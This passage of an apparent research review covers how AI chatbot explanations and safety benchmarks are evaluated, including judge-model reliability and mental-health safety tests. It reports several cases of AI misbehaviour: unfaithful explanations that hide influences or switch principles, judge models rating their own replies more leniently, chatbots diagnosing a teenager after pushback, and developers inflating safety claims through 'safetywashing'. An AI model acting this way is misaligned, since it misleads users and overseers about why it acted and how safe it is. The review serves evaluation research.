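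A high score would still be limited evidence, because the test checks for only one influence chosen by the researchers. A chatbot could learn to acknowledge every hint and still not mention that its advice depended on the patient's age. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites a method that did 35 points better on planted hints but only 2 points better on a more general set of questions. Models' explanations can also be unfaithful without any hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that support the same answer to logically contradictory questions by changing their argument.

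*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites the objection that these tests do not measure faithfulness, because they compare a model's outputs with one another without examining its inner workings. This is a good reason to distrust a passing result. A clear failure is more informative, because if adding a hint changes the answer and the explanation never mentions the hint, the explanation has left out something that affected the answer.

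### Ratings of plausibility

A language-model judge can also rate how clear or convincing an explanation is. *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans* (2024) compared ratings by ChatGPT and trained annotators, who scored explanations from three datasets for informativeness and clarity from 1 to 7. This is a sensible check for a developer who wants to know what impression an explanation will make. But a judge that agreed perfectly with the annotators would also miss the problems they miss, including when a plausible explanation is unfaithful.

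More fluent wording does not necessarily make an explanation more useful, either. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used a program to find the parts of a passage that had most influenced a model's answer to a question about it. They presented this evidence both in a stock sentence that quoted the most influential sentence and in a more fluent version written by GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5-mini then used each version to predict the original model's answer to a different question about the same passage. The stock sentence raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points, and the fluent version by only about 2. A judge that rewards fluency could easily score the less useful version higher.

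### Predicting the next answer

Hong and Roth's experiment measures simulatability, which is how much an explanation helps someone predict what a system will do in another case. Simulatability is closer to what users need than similarity or plausibility, because a person who understands why a chatbot gave some advice should be better able to tell when the advice would change.

Suppose people predict a chatbot's next answer correctly in 60% of cases without its explanation and in 62% with it, yet rate the explanation 4.5 out of 5. Despite the high rating, the explanation reduced wrong predictions only from 40 in 100 to 38, or 5% of the possible improvement. It may also have done some harm, since it could have corrected 12 predictions in every 100 and spoiled 10 others. A few dozen people would be enough to establish the high rating, but a study would need about 9,300 independent predictions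 with the explanation and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting so small a gain.

A real study came close to these figures. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a related one. They were right 61.4% of the time without GPT-4's explanation and 63.4% with it. Meanwhile, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. (They rated their confidence in the prediction rather than the explanation itself.)

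Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people anticipate the model. The evidence is thin, because each percentage comes from 700 predictions and a difference of 2 points could easily be due to chance. Confidence rose much more, which is worrying because the volunteers were still wrong more than a third of the time. Their written comments suggest this was partly because some people relied on persuasive details in the explanations that had no bearing on the model's next answer.

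Most simulatability studies use language models to make the predictions, and this study shows why that is risky. GPT-4's explanations improved people's accuracy by 2 points, but explanations from GPT-4 and two other models improved a weaker judge's accuracy by about 31 points on average and a stronger judge's by about 15. The judges could decline to guess, which may explain part of this difference by lowering their scores before they saw an explanation. But on the questions that people also answered, the judge's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guesses.

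With that caution, the strongest case for models' own explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked 18 models to make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain them. Five other models then predicted the judgement for a similar case that differed in one or two details, such as the patient's age. Mayne and colleagues measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

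normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, depending on the model, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. By the same formula, the volunteers in Hong and Roth's study achieved about 5%, though on a different task. A model's own explanation also helped more than one written by another model that had given the same answer. This suggests that the explanations contain some information about the particular model, not just about the subject.

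However, for between 5% and 15% of the explanations, all five predictors were wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it swerved, although a reader who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would drive on again.

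An explanation can also improve predictions by giving information about the task. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Llama 3's step-by-step reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points, but also improved predictions of other models' answers by an average of 18.2. About three-quarters of the benefit therefore seems to come from having the passage explained, which would help predict almost any competent model's answers. A study without this comparison would greatly overstate how much the reasoning reveals about Llama.

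Karvonen and colleagues moved the test to real conversations between users and chatbots. An investigator model looks for odd behaviour, edits the prompt to test possible causes, and samples 30 new responses for each version. In one example, Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses when explaining some computer code. After the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. This is good evidence that the names caused the error, and it does not depend on anything the model wrote about itself.

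The researchers then checked whether three tools for reading a model's internal activity helped another model predict the results of such edits. None improved on predictions made from the conversation alone. Training models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour worked well, even on new kinds of prompts, but training them to write open explanations had mixed results. Karvonen and colleagues point out that prediction is not useful in itself if one can run the experiment. An auditor with access to the model can do that, since an investigation costs only one or two dollars, but a patient in the middle of a conversation can't run 30 versions of it.

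### Making a decision with an explanation

People may be able to predict a system's decisions without using it well. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, studied both abilities using photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether each plate contained more than a given share of fat. The AI was right 75% of the time. Its explanations either showed four similar plates or listed the main ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decision. In the other, 102 people made the decision themselves, 65 of them with the AI's recommendation and explanations.

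| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the AI's decision | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred by people predicting the AI | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred by people making decisions | 37% | 63% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People predicted the AI's decisions equally well with either explanation, but when they had to decide for themselves, they overcame its errors more often with the similar plates than with the list of ingredients. The prediction task did not reveal this difference, which was the most important one. User ratings were also misleading, because the people making decisions preferred and trusted the list of ingredients more. A developer who relied on those ratings would have chosen the explanation that left people more likely to go wrong when the AI did.

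Explanations helped overall. People were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its recommendations alone, and 74% with explanations as well. But the AI was right 75% of the time by itself, so on average people with explanations did no better than the AI alone.

Buçinca and colleagues think the results differed because the prediction task forces people to study the explanation, whereas someone making a decision can skim it. In a small follow-up that fits this idea, 11 people thought aloud while making the same decisions, and 8 preferred the similar plates, as people in the prediction task had. The researchers also repeated both main experiments and got the same main results. The study shows that prediction and preference can mislead, but not how often they do so in a clinic, because the participants were online workers judging food and the study predates modern chatbots.

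### What patients, clinicians and auditors need

When a chatbot warns a patient not to combine two medicines, the patient needs to understand the danger and know what to do if they have already taken both. A clinician needs to know which interaction the warning refers to, at what doses it matters and which guideline supports it, so that they can overrule the chatbot if it is wrong. An auditor needs to find out what produced the warning and whether it would disappear if the patient insisted the combination was safe.

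| Reader | What the explanation should make possible | Closest existing score | What researchers have checked it against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Understanding the advice and acting on it safely | Similarity to a reference | Clarity ratings from volunteers |
| Clinician | Tracing the advice to evidence and rejecting it if wrong | Correct decisions when the AI is wrong | Nothing further: it measures decisions directly, but those of online workers judging food |
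| Auditor | Finding what really affected the answer | Hint tests and predictions about edited prompts | Known or measured effects of changes to the input |

These scores are most useful to auditors, although hint test results depend on the judge. None of these studies compared a score with what patients did after reading an explanation or with whether clinicians caught a chatbot's mistakes. ProKnow's knowledge-match score measures the vocabulary of questions, so it doesn't capture either outcome. Sarkar and colleagues want chatbots to show patients and clinicians which sources influenced an answer, but they call the metric for this transparency an open question.

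Arguably, the scores are bound to conflict, because a faithful explanation may be too complex to help a user. A language model's answer can depend on many small influences, and a patient could not use a complete list of them. Readers also want different amounts of detail. Clinciu and colleagues cite research in which people preferred short explanations with just enough detail to be useful, and a study in which expert users wanted every possible reason, stated as briefly and precisely as possible. If so, a good explanation for a patient will score poorly on completeness, as will a good record for an auditor on clarity.

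This is a convincing argument against using a single score for all three groups, but a short explanation still has to be true. "I'm warning you because you have kidney disease" leaves out almost everything about how the model works, but an auditor can still test it by removing the kidney disease from the message and seeing whether the warning disappears. Developers could therefore give patients a brief reason and keep the full reasoning for auditors, as long as they check that the two agree. This check matters because Young found that models acknowledged hints far more often in their reasoning than in their answers. Developers would need a separate test of whether the brief reason helps patients, such as asking patients who have read it what they would do next and having clinicians judge whether that would be safe.

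## Harmful-request benchmarks compared with one another

A chatbot that explains its answers well may still help someone commit fraud, so developers test for harmful replies separately. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, describes the usual procedure. The developer sends the chatbot a fixed set of harmful requests, and a language-model judge labels each reply as harmful or not. The safety score is the share of replies labelled harmful, so 40 out of 400 gives a score of 10%.

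These benchmarks mostly show whether a chatbot will help a person who means harm, rather than whether it protects a vulnerable user. A chatbot could refuse every request about weapons and still miss hints that a user is suicidal.

A pass-fail rate ignores how serious each failure is. A chatbot that gives three rude replies in 100 scores worse than one that gives two replies in 100 that could get someone killed. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels.

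Several studies from 2026 show that different benchmarks often give dissimilar results for the same chatbot, even though developers call all of these results safety scores.

### Five sets of requests and five scorers

In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied five benchmarks that draw their categories of harm from AI companies' usage policies. They split each benchmark into a set of requests and a scorer (the judge model and its instructions, scale and threshold), then applied every scorer to the replies to every set of requests, making 25 combinations.

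Five scorers assessed replies from 13 open models. Four were widely used chat models, three had been altered so that they rarely refuse, and six had extra training, in some cases on finance or medicine. Each model answered each request once, and all five scorers assessed that same reply, so any difference between their results could only come from the scorers.

The table shows the results for the requests from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions. All the rates except the first are approximate.

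| Scorer taken from | What makes a reply unsafe | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | It gives some level of answer | 0.974 |
| StrongREJECT | It does not refuse, and is specific and convincing | 0.45 |
| HarmEval | It raises an ethical concern | 0.35 |
| HEx-PHI | It scores at least 4 out of 5 for breaking usage policies | 0.29 |
| JailbreakBench | It contains specific harmful details | 0.12 |

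A developer could therefore cut the reported unsafe rate from 97% to 12% by switching scorers, without changing the chatbot's replies. Khan and Hadfield-Menell note that the EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate their riskiest general-purpose models, but that such rules often do not specify what makes an evaluation valid. That leaves the choice of scorer largely to the developer.

The scorers' labels differed most on borderline replies. Suppose a user asks how apps collect people's locations without permission, and the chatbot explains the practice and how to switch it off. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer would probably label this reply unsafe because it answers the question, while the JailbreakBench scorer would probably label it safe. Other replies with differing labels included refusals followed by an explanation, and ethical reflections on a hypothetical misuse of someone's mental-health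 records.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell varied a benchmark's requests and its scorer one at a time. Changing the scorer moved the unsafe rate more than changing the requests did, with a median standard deviation of 0.155 against 0.099. They reasonably call this result suggestive. The scorer mattered more for only 8 of the 13 models, and a count of 8 or more would occur by chance about 29% of the time. Their statistical test reached p = 0.05 because it also accounts for the size of the differences. The requests clearly matter too, since HarmEval's scorer gave an unsafe rate of 0.568 on HarmEval's own requests and 0.35 on those from ForbiddenQuestions.

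JailbreakBench's scorer was the most stable across sets of requests, with an average standard deviation of 0.056, compared with 0.139 for HarmEval's. Khan and Hadfield-Menell attribute this to JailbreakBench's strict threshold. It may also be partly because JailbreakBench's rates are low, which leaves them less room to vary.

A developer may care more about which model is safest than about the exact rate. The benchmarks agreed about the extremes. Google's Gemma 2 was always among the three safest models, and two models altered to rarely refuse were always among the four least safe. Rankings in the middle varied much more. Meditron3, a medical model, moved across six positions depending on the combination of requests and scorer, and one of the finance models moved across nine. A hospital could use any of these benchmarks to rule out a model that refuses almost nothing, but it could not rely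 on just one to choose between two models with similar records.

### Changing only the judge's instructions

Khan and Hadfield-Menell changed the whole scorer at once, so they could not tell whether the judge model, its instructions or the threshold mattered most. Zhang isolated the effect of the instructions by collecting six models' replies to the 400 requests in HarmBench, another benchmark, and having Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge them with 12 versions of the instructions. All 12 used the same definition of harm.

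DeepSeek V3 had a harmful rate of 13.3% with one version of the judge's instructions and 37.5% with another. Some of the differences in wording were tiny. Instructions that addressed the judge as a "seasoned content safety specialist" consistently led to higher rates than ones that addressed it as a "senior AI safety evaluator". As in the crossed study, the highest- and lowest-ranked models kept their ranks, while those in between sometimes swapped.

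Most of this instability comes from requests involving copyright. Averaged over the six models, the harmful rate ranged from about 5.7% to 17.6% depending on the judge's wording, a gap of 12 points. Copyright requests make up a quarter of HarmBench, and their rate varied by 39.6 points, which accounts for about 10 of the 12. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points. The judge's wording therefore matters much less for dangerous requests than the overall figures suggest, though the rate for chemical and biological requests still varied by 4.3 points, which is a lot when the average is 5.5%. Zhang had no human ratings, so the study can't show which wording is best.

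Judges also disagree more about advice than about obvious harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) gave six judge models the same instructions and the same replies from GPT-4o-mini. The judges agreed fairly well about the safety of English replies to requests about violence, crime and similar harms, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.60. Alpha was −0.04, no better than chance, for replies that gave advice in regulated fields such as finance, or made decisions about people. The judges still gave matching labels 74% of the time, because most of them called nearly everything safe.

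One judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, called most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give it. Averaging the judges' verdicts would hide this disagreement about what safety means. The researchers also read some verdicts from another judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found that it often overlooked missing warnings. It rated one reply safe in English and unsafe in Hindi, citing the lack of warnings only for the Hindi version. Health advice is also regulated and often depends on warnings, so similar problems seem likely there.

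### The same harm in different benchmarks

Benchmarks often report separate scores for categories such as fraud and privacy. Khan and Hadfield-Menell tested whether these scores measure what their names suggest. They used the multitrait-multimethod test, which the psychologists Campbell and Fiske devised in 1959 and which Xiao and colleagues recommend. The test uses a table of several qualities, each measured by several methods. Here the qualities are kinds of harm and the methods are benchmarks.

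For each kind of harm, they ranked the 13 models on each benchmark and calculated two average correlations. The convergent correlation is between rankings for the same harm on different benchmarks, such as privacy on HarmEval and privacy on HEx-PHI. The discriminant correlation is between rankings for different harms on the same benchmark, such as privacy and fraud on HarmEval. A kind of harm passes the test if its convergent correlation is higher than its discriminant correlation. Otherwise, a model's rank depends more on the benchmark than on the harm.

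| Kind of harm | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
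| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

The first four categories pass, but three of them by less than 0.01. Swapping two neighbouring models in a ranking of 13 changes its correlation with another ranking by at least 0.005, so margins this small mean little. The last three categories clearly fail. Two benchmarks could rank the same two models in opposite orders on privacy protection.

The high figures in the right-hand column show that a model's rank on fraud is a good guide to its rank on malware or adult content. This suggests that, for the more concrete harms, the benchmarks mostly measure a general willingness to comply with harmful requests. They measure it fairly consistently, but that consistency gives little reason to treat a fraud score as specific to fraud.

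Khan and Hadfield-Menell matched the categories by name, which weakens the test. Two benchmarks may both have a "privacy" category with different requests in it, so their rankings could differ even if both scorers were perfect.

### Benchmarks that share a stated aim

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied the same reasoning on a larger scale. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what their developers said they measured, such as reasoning, refusal or bias. They then dropped eight whose rankings were unreliable, for instance because nearly all models did well.

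Benchmarks of the same ability usually ranked the models similarly. Benchmarks with the same safety label agreed much less, and their average correlation was 0.29 lower. This gap was 0.21 for models released before October 2024 and 0.38 for later ones. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe text, many pairs of benchmarks had correlations near or below zero.

Over-refusal benchmarks check whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on these benchmarks (the average correlation was −0.42). This is what one would expect if both kinds of benchmark work, since a model that refuses everything would score perfectly on refusal and badly on over-refusal. It is also a good reason to report the two scores together.

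Some of the similarity between scores came from the design of the benchmarks. The correlation between racial and gender bias scores from the same benchmark was on average 0.72 higher than the correlation between scores for the same kind of bias from different benchmarks. A developer who reports low gender bias on one benchmark therefore has little reason to expect the same result on another.

Desai and colleagues also conclude that benchmarks are more likely to produce similar rankings when they share a language-model judge than when they test the same concept. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks because, among the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks they compared, all the judge-scored ones were refusal tests and only one refusal test used another format. This makes the effects of the judge and the concept almost impossible to separate. However, the one exception, a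 multiple-choice refusal test, grouped with other multiple-choice tests instead of with the other refusal tests.

When Desai and colleagues rescored four benchmarks with Llama 3.3 instead of Qwen3 as the judge model, all their main findings held and no statistic changed by more than 0.06. This is compatible with the large effects in the crossed study, where the instructions and thresholds also changed. A stricter scorer can also raise every model's unsafe rate without changing how the models rank.

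### Capability as a confounder

Scores on two safety benchmarks can also correlate because both depend on general capability. If each benchmark has a correlation of 0.8 with general capability and they have nothing else in common, their correlation with each other will still be about 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, which would look like convergent evidence that both measure safety. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) raises the same concern about tests of how persuasive models are.

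Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) had already shown how common the problem is in *Safetywashing*. For 26 chat models, they combined each model's scores on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into a capability score, using the weighted sum that varied most across the models. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the test results. They then correlated it with the models' scores on safety benchmarks.

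Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. The correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests moral knowledge, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A company could improve either score by training a larger model and then present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

Ren and colleagues found that more capable models tended to do slightly worse on three tests that used adversarial versions of HarmBench's requests, with correlations from −0.28 to −0.43. Capability therefore can't easily explain a good score on these tests, at least for models of that period. But Ren and colleagues did not check whether different tests of the same harm agreed, and they noted that a low correlation with capability does not make a benchmark good. Desai and colleagues and Khan and Hadfield-Menell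 did compare such tests, and their work shows that a benchmark can be unconfounded by capability and still disagree with others that have the same name.

Desai and colleagues also found that BBQ, a set of questions about social bias, seems to measure the wrong thing. In one example, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Across the 53 models, accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23).

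BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark that Desai and colleagues found in the release results for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so its correlation with capability matters. That correlation may come mainly from the half of the questions in which the text gives the answer. Ren and colleagues found that scores on these questions had a correlation of 0.77 with capability, compared with −0.37 for the ambiguous versions. BBQ included the easier versions as a comparison, but some companies reported scores on them as evidence of safety.

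### Whether safety benchmarks should agree

Benchmarks can agree weakly even when each one measures its own target well. A chatbot may refuse to help with violence but reveal private information, so a violence benchmark and a privacy benchmark would correctly rank it differently. Desai and colleagues compare safety to the Apgar score for newborns, which adds up five signs that need not rise and fall together. They think many safety concepts may similarly have several dimensions.

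This is a good answer where the benchmarks cover different harms, and it may explain much of the disagreement about privacy. It does not explain why one scorer rated 97% of a set of replies unsafe while another rated only 12% of the same set unsafe. Those scorers must have defined "unsafe" differently. Both definitions may be reasonable, since a developer might want to know how often a chatbot engages with a harmful request and also how often it gives usable details. But each score measures only one of these, so a report should not call either one simply "safety".

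If safety does have several parts, combining them into one index requires deciding how much each part matters. Doctors can check an Apgar score against what happens to the baby, but no comparable check exists for an index of safety benchmarks. There is also little evidence that a model's place on such an index would carry over to other tests. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a generalisability coefficient of 0.251 for six models on four benchmarks, where 1 would mean that the models' relative positions carried over perfectly. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite this study as showing "near-zero" generalisability, but the coefficient's 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.879. The index could be useless or very good, so it is not yet a sound basis for deciding whether to release a model.

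The small number of models is a problem for most of these studies. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks for AI agents when they tested seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but it disappeared with 18 models (0.02). The crossed study tested only 13 models, some of which are modified variants of others. All 13 are open models, as are 43 of the 53 in Desai and colleagues' study, so the results may not hold for the strongest commercial chatbots.

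Both studies also scored single replies to single requests, so they would miss a chatbot that gives in after several refusals.

Most importantly, neither study compared the scores with expert judgements or with harm to users. The scorers disagree, so they cannot all be right about the same claim, but even perfect agreement would not have shown that any of them was right. Experts could start by judging the replies that the scorers disagreed on most, since those would show which definition of "unsafe" is closest to their own. For mental-health chatbots, researchers have begun to check automatic judges against clinicians.

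## Language-model judges of mental-health safety: VERA-MH, SIM-VAIL and SAFE-Teen

In VERA-MH, SIM-VAIL and SAFE-Teen, one language model plays a user in distress and talks with the chatbot being tested. Another, the judge, rates the conversation against a rubric, and clinicians rate a sample of the same conversations to check the judge's ratings. Since no real user takes part, researchers can run thousands of conversations without exposing anyone in a crisis to an unsafe reply.

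This procedure improves on most harmful-request benchmarks, but clinicians often disagree with one another, and simulated users may not behave like real ones.

### VERA-MH's lenient first judge

Spring Health, an American mental-health company, developed VERA-MH to test how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2025) describe the first version in *VERA-MH Concept Paper*. Clinicians wrote profiles of ten users, some with acute suicidal thoughts, some with no sign of risk, and some who only hint at it. The judge rates whether the chatbot detects the risk, asks about it directly, takes appropriate action, responds supportively and stays within safe boundaries.

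Compared with fifteen clinicians, an early judge was far too lenient. It gave the top rating, "best practice", 88% of the time, while the clinicians gave it 46%. The clinicians also rated 7% of the behaviour "actively damaging", a rating the judge never used.

The judge and a clinician gave the same rating in 41% to 60% of cases, depending on which of the five aspects they rated. A program that rated everything "best practice" would have matched the clinicians 46% of the time, so the judge was hardly more informative than such a program. But two clinicians matched each other even less often, in 36% to 48% of cases, so a developer who only checked whether the judge agreed with clinicians as well as they agreed with each other would have approved it.

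The check also probably used at most 25 different conversations, which received 75 ratings in total, rather than the 75 conversations that Belli and colleagues count. If three clinicians had each rated 75 conversations on five aspects, there would be 1,125 comparisons with the judge, but the published counts fit a total of about 375.

GPT-5, Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet all scored close to the maximum in separate trials, and Belli and colleagues worried that VERA-MH would soon be too easy a test to distinguish good chatbots from better ones. A lenient judge may partly explain the high scores.

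### The second check of VERA-MH

Spring Health then made the ratings more concrete. The new categories were "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm", "high potential for harm" and "not relevant". Clinicians filled in a 30-item form about specific behaviour, such as whether the chatbot asked clearly about suicidal thoughts, and the judge received the same items. The most serious fault determined the rating for each aspect. The clinicians also received training and practice sessions, and general feedback after every 30 conversations.

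Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, tested this version on 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Three of six clinicians rated each conversation without knowing which chatbot had taken part. They agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77). Agreement with the majority of the three clinicians was 0.81 for GPT-4o, the main judge, and 0.77 to 0.82 for three other judge models.

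A majority verdict contains less random error than one person's rating, so it is easier to agree with, and the 0.81 therefore does not mean that the judge was better than a clinician. When Bentley and colleagues treated the judge as a fourth rater, alpha was 0.76, which suggests that it agreed with individual clinicians about as well as they agreed with one another. This time the judge was not lenient overall. It rated 27.8% of behaviour "best practice" and 21.8% "high potential for harm", while the clinicians gave these ratings to 30.7% and 23.9%.

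GPT-4o's remaining errors were split evenly between ratings harsher than the majority (6.6% of comparisons) and more lenient ones (6.6%). It tended to be too harsh when rating whether the chatbot guided users to human care, and too lenient when rating whether the chatbot asked about suicidal thoughts and kept within safe boundaries. In 61 cases the judge gave a milder rating to behaviour that a clinician had rated highly harmful, and in 53 it did the reverse. These totals don't support Bentley and colleagues' description of the judge as mostly erring on the side of caution. That description rests on the most common single disagreement, in which the judge chose "high potential for harm" and a clinician chose "best practice".

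For a safety test, the most important errors are the harmful replies that the judge misses. GPT-5.2 missed 15% of the clinicians' majority ratings of "high potential for harm", and Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed 23%. Sonnet also had the highest overall agreement with the clinicians (alpha), so a developer who chose a judge by alpha would have picked the one that missed the most harm.

A judge's errors would also matter more in real conversations, where harm is rarer than in this test. Suppose only 1 in 100 ratings should be "high potential for harm", and a judge catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, roughly GPT-4o's rates in this test. In 10,000 ratings, it would correctly flag 80 cases, wrongly flag 495, and miss 20 harmful ones. That might be good enough for choosing which conversations a clinician should read, but not for deciding on its own that a conversation was safe.

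The judge's agreement with the clinicians also varied by chatbot, with an alpha of 0.92 for conversations with GPT-4o and 0.71 for those with Gemini 3. Each figure comes from only 30 conversations, but the clinicians' own ratings were also most consistent for GPT-4o, and in practice sessions they had found longer, more complicated replies harder to rate consistently. Agreement measured on an older chatbot may therefore overstate agreement on a newer one.

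Spring Health paid for the study, employed all its authors and raters, and gave the authors equity. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that the clinicians may have agreed more because they work at the same company. The team has published the code, conversations and ratings, so outside clinicians could repeat the test.

### SIM-VAIL's adversarial users

Some replies harm only certain people. Repeated reassurance, for example, comforts most users but can make things worse for someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) present SIM-VAIL, which they designed to find such cases. They combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed or permission to take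 a risk.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each of the 30 resulting users, with instructions to stay in character while trying to make the chatbot fail. Each user had three conversations of up to ten turns with each of nine chatbots, for 810 conversations in total. Claude Opus 4.5 rated whole conversations from 1 to 10 on each of 13 mental-health dimensions, and Sonnet 4.5 rated single exchanges (one user message and the reply).

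Concern was highest when the user had symptoms of psychosis or mania. Grok 4 had the worst scores and Sonnet 4.5 the best. Since Sonnet had also simulated the users, Weilnhammer and colleagues retested it with GPT-5 as both user and judge. Sonnet's average concern score rose from 1.02 to 1.9, which they compared with 3.02 for the next-best chatbot. But that chatbot's score came from the original test, so the comparison doesn't fully rule out an advantage for Sonnet. In another test, four judge models tended to rate their own replies as less concerning than other judges did.

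### Why SIM-VAIL's judge has three different agreement figures

Weilnhammer and colleagues report several checks of the judge, with very different results:

| What they compared | What was rated | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | Whole conversations | 0.91 |
| The judge and one psychiatrist | Whole conversations | 0.73 |
| The judge and 27 doctors | Single exchanges | 0.49 |

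(The 0.73 is an intraclass correlation and the others are ordinary correlations, so small differences between them would mean little.)

Disagreement among the doctors explains much of why the lowest figure, 0.49, is so low. They gave 488 ratings of 375 exchanges, and when two doctors rated the same exchange, their ratings correlated at only 0.41. This estimates the reliability of one doctor's rating. By the reliability formula, a judge's correlation with single ratings can therefore be at most √0.41, or about 0.64. The observed 0.49 is about 77% of that maximum, so the judge's correlation with the doctors' shared view may be about 0.77.

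This correction assumes that the doctors' disagreements are random. The 0.49 may also be somewhat high, because the researchers picked similar numbers of exchanges from each of the judge's ten score levels. Ordinary conversations would probably include fewer extreme cases, which are the easiest to rank. The researchers also subtracted each doctor's average rating before calculating the correlation, so the correlation can't show whether the judge was more lenient than the doctors overall.

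The two language models agree so closely partly because they make few random errors. When the researchers reworded the rubric or shortened the judge's general instructions, its scores barely changed (the intraclass correlation was 0.96 in both tests). This is reassuring because Zhang found that small changes in wording could shift a harmful rate considerably. But two models can make the same mistakes, so their agreement of 0.91 is weak evidence of validity.

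The psychiatrist was Weilnhammer himself. He rated a third of the conversations and, unlike the 27 doctors, could consider each one as a whole. He had also helped write the user profiles and choose the 13 dimensions, so he knew what the scores were meant to capture. A psychiatrist from outside the project might agree less. None of the 27 doctors is known to be a psychiatrist. Of the ten who gave a specialty, six were family doctors, three were non-specialists and one was an anaesthetist.

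Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the judge is at least as reliable as an independent clinician, because it correlates more strongly with a doctor (0.49) than two doctors do with each other (0.41). This is a weak test when doctors disagree so much. A judge without random error could reach 0.41 while correlating at only 0.64 with the doctors' shared view, leaving about 59% of the variation in that view unexplained. VERA-MH's first judge passed a similar comparison even though it never recognised damaging behaviour.

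The UK government's AI Security Institute funded the simulations, and two of its staff co-wrote the paper. Microsoft AI paid for the doctors' ratings, employs one of the two lead researchers, and pays the other, Weilnhammer, as a consultant. Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, was not among the nine tested.

### SAFE-Teen and the teenager who pushes back

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbots with simulated users aged 13 to 17, using 106 scenarios written by clinicians. When a conversation reaches a chosen point, such as the chatbot refusing a request, the program copies it and continues each copy with a different response from the teenager, such as accepting the refusal or continuing to press. Because the copies are identical up to that point, the researchers can estimate how much the teenager's behaviour affects the chatbot's safety.

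They found that pushback from the teenager often matters. When the teenager pushed back, the rate at which chatbots gave a mental-health diagnosis rose by 11.8 percentage points. In one conversation, a 16-year-old with nightmares about being hit as a child asks whether they have post-traumatic stress disorder. Claude Sonnet 5.5 first replies that it can't diagnose anyone, but after several more requests it tells the teenager that they probably have the disorder or something close to it. A test that scored only the first reply could easily have passed the chatbot.

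Half of the 32,555 conversations included an instruction that told the chatbot the user's age and how to keep teenagers safe. The instruction lowered the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%. Failures involving emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, but failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%, which an overall safety score would not show.

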